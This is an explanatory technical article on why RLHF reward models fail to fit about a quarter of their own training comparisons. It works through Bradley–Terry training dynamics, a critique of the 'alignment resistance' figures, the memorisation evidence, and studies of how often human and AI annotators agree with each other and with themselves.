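# Why reward models fail to fit their own training preferences

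## How a reward model learns from comparisons and when it counts as wrong

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer with a single number. Developers of chat assistants train reward models on human judgements because qualities like helpfulness or tact are hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise. Each training item is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

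*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) both found that, after training, a reward model scores the rejected answer higher in about a quarter of the comparisons it was trained on. Whether this is surprising depends on how training constrains the scores.

### Where the comparisons come from

Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives a simple example of a comparison. The prompt is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, but many real comparisons are much closer.

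*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, an AI developer, gathered the dataset behind both of the findings above. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. They picked the more helpful and honest reply in one part of the dataset, while in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which then serves as the rejected answer. Anthropic largely let the workers decide by intuition what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers also marked how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest marks and weighted the rest equally, so the data doesn't distinguish a mild preference from an overwhelming one.

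Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people choose the best of four texts. Some rating scales allow ties and others require the annotator to prefer one text, but almost everyone reduces the ratings to chosen and rejected before training, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8*. A few kinds of comparison need no annotator, such as when a program pairs a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one. In these cases the text alone determines the label, which is rarely true of human preferences.

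The trained reward model scores answers in place of the annotators. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Rejection sampling is simpler. The language model writes several answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues mostly drew 16 candidates when they did this. Both methods use the reward model's ranking rather than the annotators' labels, even where the two disagree.

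### From scores to probabilities

What ties the scores to the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning the strengths of two competitors into the odds that one beats the other. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

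P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference matters. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so a score means little on its own.

The Bradley–Terry formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula from annotators who are perfectly consistent. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution across annotators. A probability of 0.73 can therefore mean that each annotator would pick A 73% of the time, or that 73% of annotators would always pick A and 27% would always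 pick B. One label per comparison is not enough to distinguish these cases.

To build the network, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. Training then adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Call the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score the margin, m. The loss on one comparison is

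loss = −ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)),

and training lowers its average over the dataset. This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A few values show how it behaves:

| Margin | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Push, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
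| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

### What one training step does

The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how much a comparison changes the scores. If the two scores could move freely, a gradient step of size η would raise the chosen answer's score by η·σ(−m) and lower the rejected answer's by the same amount. The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite label. It is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.73 at a margin of −1, and it can never exceed 1. A comparison at −5 therefore has only about a third more effect than one at −1, so a few badly missed labels cannot outweigh many ordinary ones.

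In a network the scores cannot move freely, because all of them depend on the same parameters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out what follows in the simplest case, where only the final layer learns. Write h for the list of numbers with which the language model represents a prompt and answer. One step on a comparison changes the score of any other answer by

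η · σ(−m) · ⟨h(other), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, a measure of how far two lists of numbers point the same way. Answers that resemble the chosen one more than the rejected one go up, and the rest go down.

A gradient step on the final layer for one comparison increases that comparison's margin m by η·σ(−m) times the squared distance between the representations of its two answers, where η is the learning rate. The step always helps, but hardly at all when the network represents the two answers almost identically. The same step can raise or lower the margin of a different comparison. For example, a step on a comparison that favours the more detailed answer raises the margin of others that favour detail and lowers the margin of those that favour brevity. Razin and colleagues derived this behaviour for the final layer, and it still appeared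 in their experiments, where they trained every layer.

### When the model counts as wrong

Training accuracy is the share of training comparisons with a positive margin, and an unfit comparison is one with a negative margin. Held-out accuracy is the same share for comparisons not used in training. Razin and colleagues define accuracy so that an exact tie gets half credit. The size of the margin doesn't affect accuracy, so a margin of 0.01 counts as right and −0.01 as wrong, though their losses are almost the same. "Wrong" here means only that the score ordering contradicts the label, which may itself be mistaken.

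A good reward model should contradict some of its training labels. If one answer scores exactly 1 higher than the other in each of 100 comparisons, and the predicted probabilities are accurate, about 73 labels favour the higher-scoring answer and 27 favour the other. The loss is 0.31 on each of the 73 and 1.31 on each of the 27, an average of 0.58. Widening the gap to 3 lowers the loss on the 73 but raises it much more on the 27, so the average rises to 0.86. Reversing the order to fit the 27 raises the average to 1.04. If the same gap must apply to all 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, which contradicts 27 labels. At that gap, the 73 labels each push to widen it with a strength of 0.27 and the 27 each push to narrow it with a strength of 0.73, so the two totals balance at about 20.

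Real reward models come close to this. Bai and colleagues grouped comparisons by score difference and checked how often the higher-scoring answer was the chosen one. A model trained only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. If each fresh label has a 73% chance of favoring one answer and a 27% chance of favoring the other, no model can average more than 73% accuracy on those labels.

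Twenty-seven percent is also very close to the share of training comparisons that Wang and colleagues and Revel and colleagues found reward models failed to fit. But the unpredictability of people's choices doesn't by itself explain that failure, because the ceiling it puts on accuracy applies to labels the model has not seen, not to the ones it was trained on.

### Why unpredictable labels are not enough

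A lookup table could replace the network, with one row for each answer and a score that training can set independently. If no answer appears in more than one comparison and each comparison has one label, training can give every chosen answer a score of 5 and every rejected answer −5. Every margin is then 10, the average loss is below 0.0001, and training accuracy is 100%. This would work whatever the answers contained and however the annotators chose, even if they had tossed coins. But the table has no scores for new answers, so its held-out accuracy is 50%.

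Equally unpredictable labels give about 27% training errors when the same pair recurs many times and none when it appears only once. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, and option 1 with option 3 once. Option 1 has a 0.73 probability of winning each comparison. It therefore beats option 2 about 731 times, the fitted gap between their scores settles near ln(731/269) = 1, and about 269 comparisons stay unfit however long training runs. Option 3 has a 0.27 probability of winning its single comparison. If it wins, the fitted gap grows towards infinity in its favour, and the table ranks the two options wrongly while fitting its training label perfectly.

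A table of scores can fit every label unless some chain of labels leads from an answer back to itself. The shortest such chain is two opposite labels on the same pair, and a longer one is a preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Fang and colleagues cite a related result that Ford proved in 1957: the best-fitting scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group contains an item that beats one in the other. An answer that appears only once and wins violates this condition because nothing beats it, so its score can rise without limit.

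Sun and colleagues note that preference datasets for reward modelling typically compare each answer to a prompt with only one other answer, once, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. By contrast, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between whole language models, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons. Some developers have a labeller rank several answers to one prompt and then split the ranking into pairs. Those pairs overlap but cannot contradict one another, because they all come from a single ranking.

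Unlike a table, a network computes its scores from features that many answers share, so it can fit every comparison only if some setting of its parameters makes every margin positive. Razin and colleagues prove that if such a setting exists, gradient descent with small enough steps eventually brings training accuracy to 100%, assuming single-token answers and training only the final layer. In an experiment, they trained a reward model with a billion parameters to tell whether an answer traced a route through a set of connected points that visits each point exactly once. It reached 100% accuracy on the training comparisons and 98% on held-out ones.

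Unpredictable labels alone therefore cannot cause training errors. Errors occur only if the labels impose contradictory constraints, the model cannot represent them, or training stops before the model has memorised the labels.

### What the noise does decide

Stopping training early would do no harm if the reward model were a table with a separate score for each answer. Zhu and colleagues show that a single gradient step from equal scores sets the gap between two answers in proportion to the difference in their net wins, so for a pair compared once, the gap already favours the chosen answer. Stopping early leaves errors only because comparisons in a network share parameters.

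Suppose that 100 comparisons, each on a different prompt, pair a courteous answer with a curt one, and that 73 labels favour the courteous answer. In the network's representation, each comparison has a common part, the courtesy, and a private part, which is everything specific to those two texts. For simplicity, assume the private parts don't overlap. Starting from equal scores, one training step on all 100 comparisons pushes courtesy up 73 times and down 27 times, a net of 46 pushes up, while each private part gets one push. The 27 dissenting comparisons therefore have negative margins after the step, unless their private parts are more than 46 times as strong as the common part, measured by squared length. Further training would eventually fit them all, because strengthening one private part doesn't affect the others. If training stops before then, the model has learned that people like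 courtesy but misses those 27 labels. They remain unfit because training stopped early, but the annotators' disagreement determines which labels are missed.

Developers often stop training a reward model after one epoch, which is one pass through the whole dataset. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019 to avoid overfitting, and Bai and colleagues did it for most of their models. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is still the most common practice. Zhu and colleagues found that the loss on fresh comparisons began to worsen after one or two epochs of ordinary training.

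*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model, including that preferences form no cycles, that one number captures them and that it makes no difference who the annotator was. All of these often fail in practice, but a false assumption does not by itself produce a comparison the model fails to fit, and each failure can lead to one in a different way. Disagreement between annotators creates a contradiction only when the same pair carries both labels. Otherwise, it only affects which labels look inconsistent with the rest. Cycles are always contradictions, but they can appear only when the same answers recur in several comparisons with one another. Hidden context, meaning anything that influenced the label but is missing from the model's input, has much the same effect as disagreement, because the network cannot distinguish two annotators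 with different criteria from one inconsistent annotator. Limited capacity can leave the network unable to represent all the labels. Even if it can represent them, training may not fit them because of regularisation, meaning any feature of training that keeps the model from fitting individual labels as closely as it could, such as a limit on the number of epochs.

These causes of error lead to different predictions. Training for more epochs should fix errors caused by stopping early, but not those caused by true contradictions in the data. If the model's capacity is too small, extra training will stop reducing the errors, but a larger network will reduce them further.

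## How many training comparisons stay wrong after training

Developers of reward models usually report held-out accuracy, which doesn't measure how many training comparisons the model still gets wrong. To find that number, Revel and colleagues had a public reward model score its own training comparisons and counted how often the rejected answer scored higher.

### One network before and after training

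The data were 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. The two reward models came from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant. Both used DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 435 million parameters. OpenAssistant trained the first reward model on three other datasets, which cover answers to factual questions, summaries, and replies to instructions. It trained the second, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), on those three datasets and Anthropic's comparisons.

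The first network had never seen Anthropic's comparisons and agreed with 57% of the labels, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The second agreed with 74%, so it still disagreed with 26% after training. Revel and colleagues call this share "alignment resistance". A comparison counts towards it whenever its margin is negative, whatever the reason, so the share doesn't show that the network resists training, despite the name.

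The abstract of Revel and colleagues ties the 26% to parts of the dataset where a language model disagreed with the human labels, while the body of the paper gives it for the whole dataset. The body is right. It sorts all the comparisons into four groups, and the two unfit groups add up to 26%:

| First network → second network | Share of comparisons | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
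| Right → right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong → right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong → wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right → wrong | 8% | 47% |

The last column comes from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that Revel and colleagues used as a second annotator.

The two networks' errors are closely related. The second network got wrong 41% of the comparisons that the first got wrong, but only 14% of those that the first got right. If the errors were unrelated, both figures would be 26%. Both networks started from the same language model and learned from the same three other datasets, so in a good part of the comparisons that stay wrong, the network already favored the response that Anthropic's label rejects, and training on Anthropic's labels didn't outweigh that.

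The 8% of comparisons that went from right to wrong are harder to interpret. Training on one comparison can lower the margin of another, so we should expect some reversals. But if OpenAssistant trained the second network from scratch instead of continuing from the first, some of the reversals are due to chance variation between the two training runs.

### What training changed

To find out what the scores depend on, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label all 321,600 conversations, two per comparison, for features such as whether the final answer was helpful, harmless, eloquent or a refusal. They then estimated how much each feature adds to an answer's score when the prompt and the other features stay the same.

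The score for harmlessness changed most. The first network scored a harmless answer 0.85 lower than a harmful one, and the second scored it 2.09 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this raises the predicted probability of choosing the harmless answer from 30% to 89%. The score for refusing a request rose from −0.12 to 0.61, and the score for breaching someone's privacy fell from 0.50 to −1.10. Eloquence still raised an answer's score, but by 0.81 instead of 1.40. Training on Anthropic's comparisons clearly taught the network what their collectors intended, even though it still got a quarter of them wrong.

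Individual coefficients should be interpreted with some caution because the features overlap. The second network appears to score coherent answers 0.38 lower than incoherent ones, although GPT-4 Turbo labeled 87% of the chosen answers as coherent and only 80% of the rejected ones. Coherent answers also tend to be helpful and eloquent, and the regression may have attributed too much of the score to those features.

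Revel and colleagues also measured how far training moved each comparison. They treated its two scores as the coordinates of a point and took the angle at the origin between the points before and after training. This measure is less useful than the counts because adding a constant to every score changes the angles but none of the network's predictions.

### Which comparisons stay unfit

The same features predict which comparisons the second network fails to fit. Other things being equal, the network is 13 percentage points more likely to fail on a comparison if the rejected answer is a refusal, 12 points if it is eloquent, 11 if it is harmless and 9 if it is helpful. These qualities in the chosen answer make failure 8 to 11 points less likely. An insult or sexual content in the chosen answer makes failure about 9 points more likely. Honesty makes no measurable difference in either answer.

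These percentage points assume that the analysis was an ordinary linear regression, in which a coefficient of 0.117 for an eloquent rejected answer means 11.7 percentage points. Revel and colleagues describe it as a logistic regression, which would make the coefficient a change in log-odds, but the published standard errors are too small for that. With 160,800 comparisons, the standard error for a yes-or-no feature in a logistic regression cannot be less than 4/√160,800, or about 0.01. The published value for eloquence is 0.003, which is about what a linear regression would give.

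Revel and colleagues conclude that misfits arise partly when the rejected answer is too good or the chosen answer too bad. This follows almost automatically from what the network learned, because a network that adds about 2 points for harmlessness will tend to score the less harmful answer higher even when the other answer is labelled as better. The regression therefore shows that the network applies its general rules to the unfit comparisons too, but not whether the rule or the label is wrong in a given case.

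Where the trained reward models disagree with the human labels, GPT-4 Turbo's judgments seem to support the reward models. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in 86% of the comparisons that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. Revel and colleagues infer that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that the human labels sometimes contradict.

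However, these percentages can only cover the minority of comparisons where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored one answer. The model read each conversation separately and labeled the final answer as helpful or not and as harmless or not. Revel and colleagues then counted the helpful answer as preferred, and used the harmlessness label only if both answers had the same helpfulness label. In 73% of comparisons, the two answers matched on both labels, so neither was preferred.

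The 73% probably overstates how many pairs are hard to tell apart, though Revel and colleagues take it as evidence that many are. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 78% of the chosen answers and 70% of the rejected ones as helpful, and at least 90% of both as harmless. Many ties must therefore be between two acceptable answers, and two yes-or-no flags can't show whether one is clearer or more complete.

The scores are better evidence that the answers are similar, since the network gave the two answers in most pairs nearly the same score. Revel and colleagues also read some of the pairs and often could not distinguish the answers. In one example, a user asks whether shooting at a Chinese flag would lead to jail. One answer tells the user to find another way to express themselves, and the other tells them to stop asking questions about the United States government. Neither answers the question, and it would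 be hard to guess which one the annotator chose.

By a rough calculation, GPT-4 Turbo's flags can explain little of the 26%. Suppose that it had a preference equally often in all four groups. Then about 19% of the dataset is unfit with no preference from GPT-4 Turbo, about 4% is unfit with GPT-4 Turbo contradicting the label, and about 3% is unfit even though GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label. The 4% is probably an overestimate if unfit pairs are more alike than others, as Revel and colleagues suggest. Under the same assumption of equal preference rates, about 54% of the comparisons where GPT-4 Turbo contradicted the human label would be unfit, which is twice the abstract's figure and confirms that the abstract is mistaken.

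Even the 4% can include good labels. In about 44,000 of the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, workers were trying to provoke harmful behaviour. If the chosen reply is a refusal and the rejected reply helps with the harmful request, GPT-4 Turbo may flag only the rejected reply as helpful. The rule that puts helpfulness first then counts this as a disagreement with the human label, even though the label is what Anthropic wanted. This may be why GPT-4 Turbo agreed less often with the labels the network learned from Anthropic's data (74%) than with those it already fitted before training (86%).

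GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also make the same mistakes. The reward model scores eloquent and cheerful answers higher, and if GPT-4 Turbo tends to flag such answers as helpful, the two will agree for a reason unrelated to helpfulness. This could happen even though they were trained separately, because both started from large amounts of human writing. To test the flags, Revel and colleagues relabelled 1% of the data with two smaller language models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. These largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness and somewhat less about helpfulness, but their agreement about eloquence and sentiment was sometimes no better than chance.

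### What happens when the wording changes

Revel and colleagues also tested whether the fit holds when the wording changes. They had Mistral 7B rewrite a random 1% of the comparisons, about 1,600, telling it to change only vocabulary and grammar and to keep each sentence's meaning and intensity. A separate program rated how similar the original and rewritten texts were in meaning, and the average was about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. The second network agreed with 71% of the labels on the rewritten comparisons, 3 points fewer than before.

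They then looked for changes in the text that accompanied a comparison becoming unfit, excluding cases where rewriting had changed the helpfulness or harmlessness flag. Of the twelve effects they estimated for coherence, eloquence and sentiment, two were statistically significant. A comparison was more likely to become unfit if the chosen answer became less positive in tone or the rejected answer became more positive. (The paper's text uses "chosen" in both cases, but the second coefficient is for rejected answers.) Both effects remain significant after correcting for the twelve tests, but they depend on GPT-4 Turbo's sentiment flags, which the other language models reproduced poorly.

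The 3-point drop is also evidence about memorisation. If a network has memorised the exact text of a comparison, rewriting the text should remove much of the benefit and bring accuracy down towards the held-out level. Rewriting took this network more than halfway from 74% to its held-out accuracy of 69%. The test can't separate lost memorisation from damage done by the rewriting, but it limits how large either could be. If the rewriting did not accidentally help the network, the exact wording of the training comparisons contributed at most about 3 points to the 74%.

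### Comparing the results with the developers' own figures

The held-out figure comes from OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, a page that documents the second network and lists its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training. It allows a check on the accuracies that Revel and colleagues report:

| Dataset | First network, held-out | Second network, held-out | Accuracy according to Revel and colleagues |
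|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 55.6% | 69.3% | 57% (first), 74% (second) |
| WebGPT, answers to factual questions | 61.1% | 61.6% | 51% |
| Summaries | 72.2% | 71.5% | 34% |
| Synthetic replies to instructions | 99.9% | 99.9% | – |

The results for Anthropic's comparisons are consistent, but those for WebGPT and the summaries are not. Revel and colleagues report that 49% of the WebGPT comparisons and 66% of the summary comparisons are unfit, though OpenAssistant trained both networks on these datasets. A network that gets 72% of unseen summary comparisons right should not get only 34% right on a collection that includes its own training data. Revel and colleagues attribute a "small discrepancy" to the way OpenAssistant shortened texts to save computing power, but the 38-point gap on summaries is not small.

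The 66% may actually be the share that the network got right, which would put it within about 6 points of OpenAssistant's figure. The same correction doesn't work for WebGPT, where 49% would still be 12 points too low. Whatever went wrong, these two figures are not good evidence that reward models fail to fit most of their training data, and any estimate of the unfit share should exclude them.

The last row shows how much accuracy depends on the data. The same kind of 435-million-parameter network got almost every synthetic comparison right, including ones it had never seen, but only 61% right when the labels reflected people's judgements of answers to factual questions. OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern gives away the better answer in the synthetic dataset.

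### How much the network memorised

A network that memorised nothing would be as accurate on its training comparisons as on held-out comparisons of the same difficulty, so the gap between the two accuracies indicates how much it has memorised. On Anthropic's comparisons, OpenAssistant's second network scores 74% in training and 69% on held-out data, a gap of about 5 points.

Part of that gap has another source. The first network never trained on Anthropic's comparisons, so both of its figures measure accuracy on unseen data, yet they differ by about 1.4 points. The comparisons Revel and colleagues used seem slightly easier than OpenAssistant's held-out ones, or the two groups processed the texts differently. Subtracting that difference leaves a gap of a little over 3 points.

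Without memorisation, the network would miss about 31% of the comparisons. Training on those comparisons corrected between a tenth and a sixth of these errors. The remaining errors are about what one would expect from a network that had learned general rules from the data and applied them to comparisons it had never seen. "Alignment resistance" is therefore a misleading name for most of the 26%, because the network learned very little about individual labels.

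The network is small and old by current standards, and the answers in the dataset come from Anthropic's models of 2022 or earlier. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, about 120 times the size of this one, and found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both model size and the amount of data. A larger network would probably get more of Anthropic's held-out comparisons right. But the figure of about a quarter isn't peculiar to DeBERTa, because the ten-model ensemble in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* had a negative average margin on about 25% of the same data.

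### What other developers report

Few other published figures can be compared with the 74%, because most of them measure something else. Bai and colleagues set aside 5% of their data for testing and usually trained for one epoch. They plotted accuracy during training, but in the first epoch the network scores each comparison before learning from it, so this is accuracy on unseen data. Measuring training accuracy requires scoring the comparisons again after training, as Revel and colleagues did.

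Bai and colleagues also report 86% accuracy on a separate set of comparisons that researchers put together to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. People averaged 75% on the same set. In a few of its mistakes, the model scored a polished but misleading answer well above an honest admission of ignorance. The test comparisons came from a different source than the training comparisons, so the 86% is neither training accuracy nor held-out accuracy in the usual sense.

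Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that the reward models for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, predicted about 72% of the choices of labellers who had contributed training data and about 70% of the choices of labellers who had not. The small gap mainly shows that what the models learned from one group of labellers carried over to another. Meta's main reward model for helpfulness in Llama 2, released in 2023, reached about 63% on the company's held-out comparisons. The lower figure doesn't mean that Meta's model is worse than Anthropic's, because Meta kept comparisons in which annotators saw a negligible difference, while Bai and colleagues at Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

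More recent reward models often have much higher scores because developers test them on benchmarks. *HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, describes a 2024 NVIDIA reward model that scored 92% on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons in which one answer is meant to be clearly better. A model can score this high and still get a large share of its training comparisons wrong, because a general rule gets the clear cases right. The score may also be inflated, since reward models did markedly worse on RewardBench 2, a 2025 successor that left out prompts resembling common training data.

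In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained one-billion-parameter reward models, based on Llama 3.2, on two newer datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 comparisons from 1,400 people, who rated answers by 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 comparisons from about 770 people, all between answers by a single language model. Held-out accuracy was highest after one epoch, at about 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. Both are close to OpenAssistant's 69%, even though the people, the answers and the network were all different.

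Verhoeven and colleagues then deliberately trained for three epochs. They repeated this on 25 different selections of each dataset, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and held out for the other five. Each person's comparisons were either all in the training data or all held out, so no model was tested on the tastes of someone it had trained on. When a comparison was in the training data, the model usually gave its label a high probability. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, as it would if the models remembered comparisons from the previous one. In still longer runs the pattern continued until, in the researchers' judgement, the model had memorised every comparison, while held-out accuracy got worse.

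A reward model that gets only 65% of unseen comparisons right can still fit nearly all of its training comparisons if it is trained for long enough. OpenAssistant's reward model had similar accuracy on unseen comparisons but reached only 74% on its training data. The 26% it got wrong depends on how it was trained as well as on the dataset, and a few more epochs on the same labels could have made that figure much smaller.

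## Annotators who disagree with each other and with themselves

OpenAssistant's second reward model gets about 31% of Anthropic's held-out comparisons wrong. Any reward model would make some of these errors, because annotators' choices are partly unpredictable. The number of unavoidable errors depends on how often two annotators choose the same answer.

Annotators can disagree because their preferences differ or because each of them is inconsistent. If 73% of labels favour answer A, two randomly chosen annotators agree 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²) in either case. Asking the same annotators again distinguishes the two causes. Those with firm preferences always repeat their choice, while those who each pick A 73% of the time repeat it only 61% of the time.

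Let q be the probability that an annotator picks response A over response B, which may vary from person to person. If repeated choices are independent, the chance that one person makes the same choice twice exceeds the chance that two people agree by 2·Var(q), where Var(q) is the variance of q across annotators. This difference measures stable differences between people. If it is zero, annotators disagree with each other only because each of them is inconsistent.

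### How often annotators agree

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 test comparisons, a rate the paper describes as poor. Choosing at random between two answers would produce 50% agreement. Bai and colleagues had selected the crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the model and had not checked whether the crowdworkers' choices matched the researchers'.

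OpenAI supervised its annotators more closely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company screened about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a chat room. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI had not screened agreed 77.3% of the time, so high agreement isn't a reliable sign of careful selection.

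Agreement also depends on how close the two answers are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when they compared a human-written summary with one from a simpler model. When they discussed the comparisons first, agreement rose to about 95%. Either they pointed out things that the others had missed, or they persuaded each other to agree.

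Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. According to *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Student annotators in *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

How ties are treated can change these figures by several points. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 of Anthropic's comparisons. Two students labeled each comparison and could answer that neither response was better. They gave the same answer in 59% of comparisons and chose opposite responses in 19%. In the remaining 22%, one had a preference and the other did not.

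About 20% of the students' judgments were ties. Given these figures, both students had a preference in about 69% of comparisons and agreed in about 72% of those. If they had tossed a coin whenever they saw no difference, they would have agreed about 66% of the time. The same people judging the same answers can therefore have an agreement rate of 66% or 72%, depending on how ties are treated.

Other studies that allowed ties found fewer direct contradictions. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and outside annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 comparisons and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges of research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. Many disagreements are about whether two options differ enough to matter, which a dataset can't show if it records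 only "chosen" and "rejected".

### How often annotators repeat their own choices

Retests of human annotators are much rarer. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, point out that existing benchmarks for generated text have no data on whether human judges repeat their own verdicts.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest with chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer drew on stored facts about the participant, and the other did not. Three days later, ten people judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

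| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Even when people had called one answer much better, they failed to repeat the preference about a quarter of the time. But with only 75 repeats, people's overall rate of agreement with themselves could plausibly be from 57% to 77%, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is even larger because ten people made all the judgements. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their models only on the strong ones.

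Some of the 24 changed judgements may have been switches to a tie rather than reversals, because participants could say the second time that the two answers were about the same. Ties made up 18% of the judgements in the study's filtered dataset. If ties were equally common among the repeats, participants who expressed a preference both times chose the same answer about 83% of the time.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's students also judged the same answers twice, once by rating each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two. A student's ratings and choice favoured opposite answers in 12% of comparisons, while two different students chose opposite answers in 19%. Some of the 12% may come from the change of format, since people notice different things when they rate an answer alone than when they compare it with another.

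Evaluations of machine translation provide more data, because organisers often repeat items on purpose. They measure agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one series of evaluations, annotators reached at most 0.40 with each other and 0.65 with themselves. Annotators therefore seem to disagree both because individuals are inconsistent and because there are stable differences between them, at least when they judge translations.

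People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their new rating was always within one point of the old one. Two different annotators' ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other in about 78% of cases. A one-point margin is generous on a five-point scale, though, and the annotators did not have to choose the better answer.

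General preferences also seem more stable than choices between individual answers. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people agreed that the instructions they had written for an ideal AI about 22 months earlier still represented their preferences. They could see their old instructions when they answered, though, which makes agreement easy. And someone who consistently wants concise answers can still be unsure which of two answers is better.

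Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that an annotator who changes their choice may have had only a weak preference, or none at all. The cause makes no difference for predicting labels, because a model cannot predict which response an undecided annotator will choose.

### AI annotators

Developers also use language models to label comparisons, and the models' labels can be inconsistent too. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times each on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers or declares a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

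Newer models look more consistent, although the test was different. *Distill, Debate, Discover* reversed the order of the answers and found that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89.0% of comparisons on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Claude Opus 4.8 kept its verdict in at least 80.3% of comparisons on those criteria, but in only 72% to 76% on significance and clarity.

Turning off random sampling makes a model's output repeatable but no more accurate. In a test where models checked summaries for factual errors, Qwen 3 was about 79% accurate with or without sampling, while a majority vote over three sampled runs reached 80.6%.

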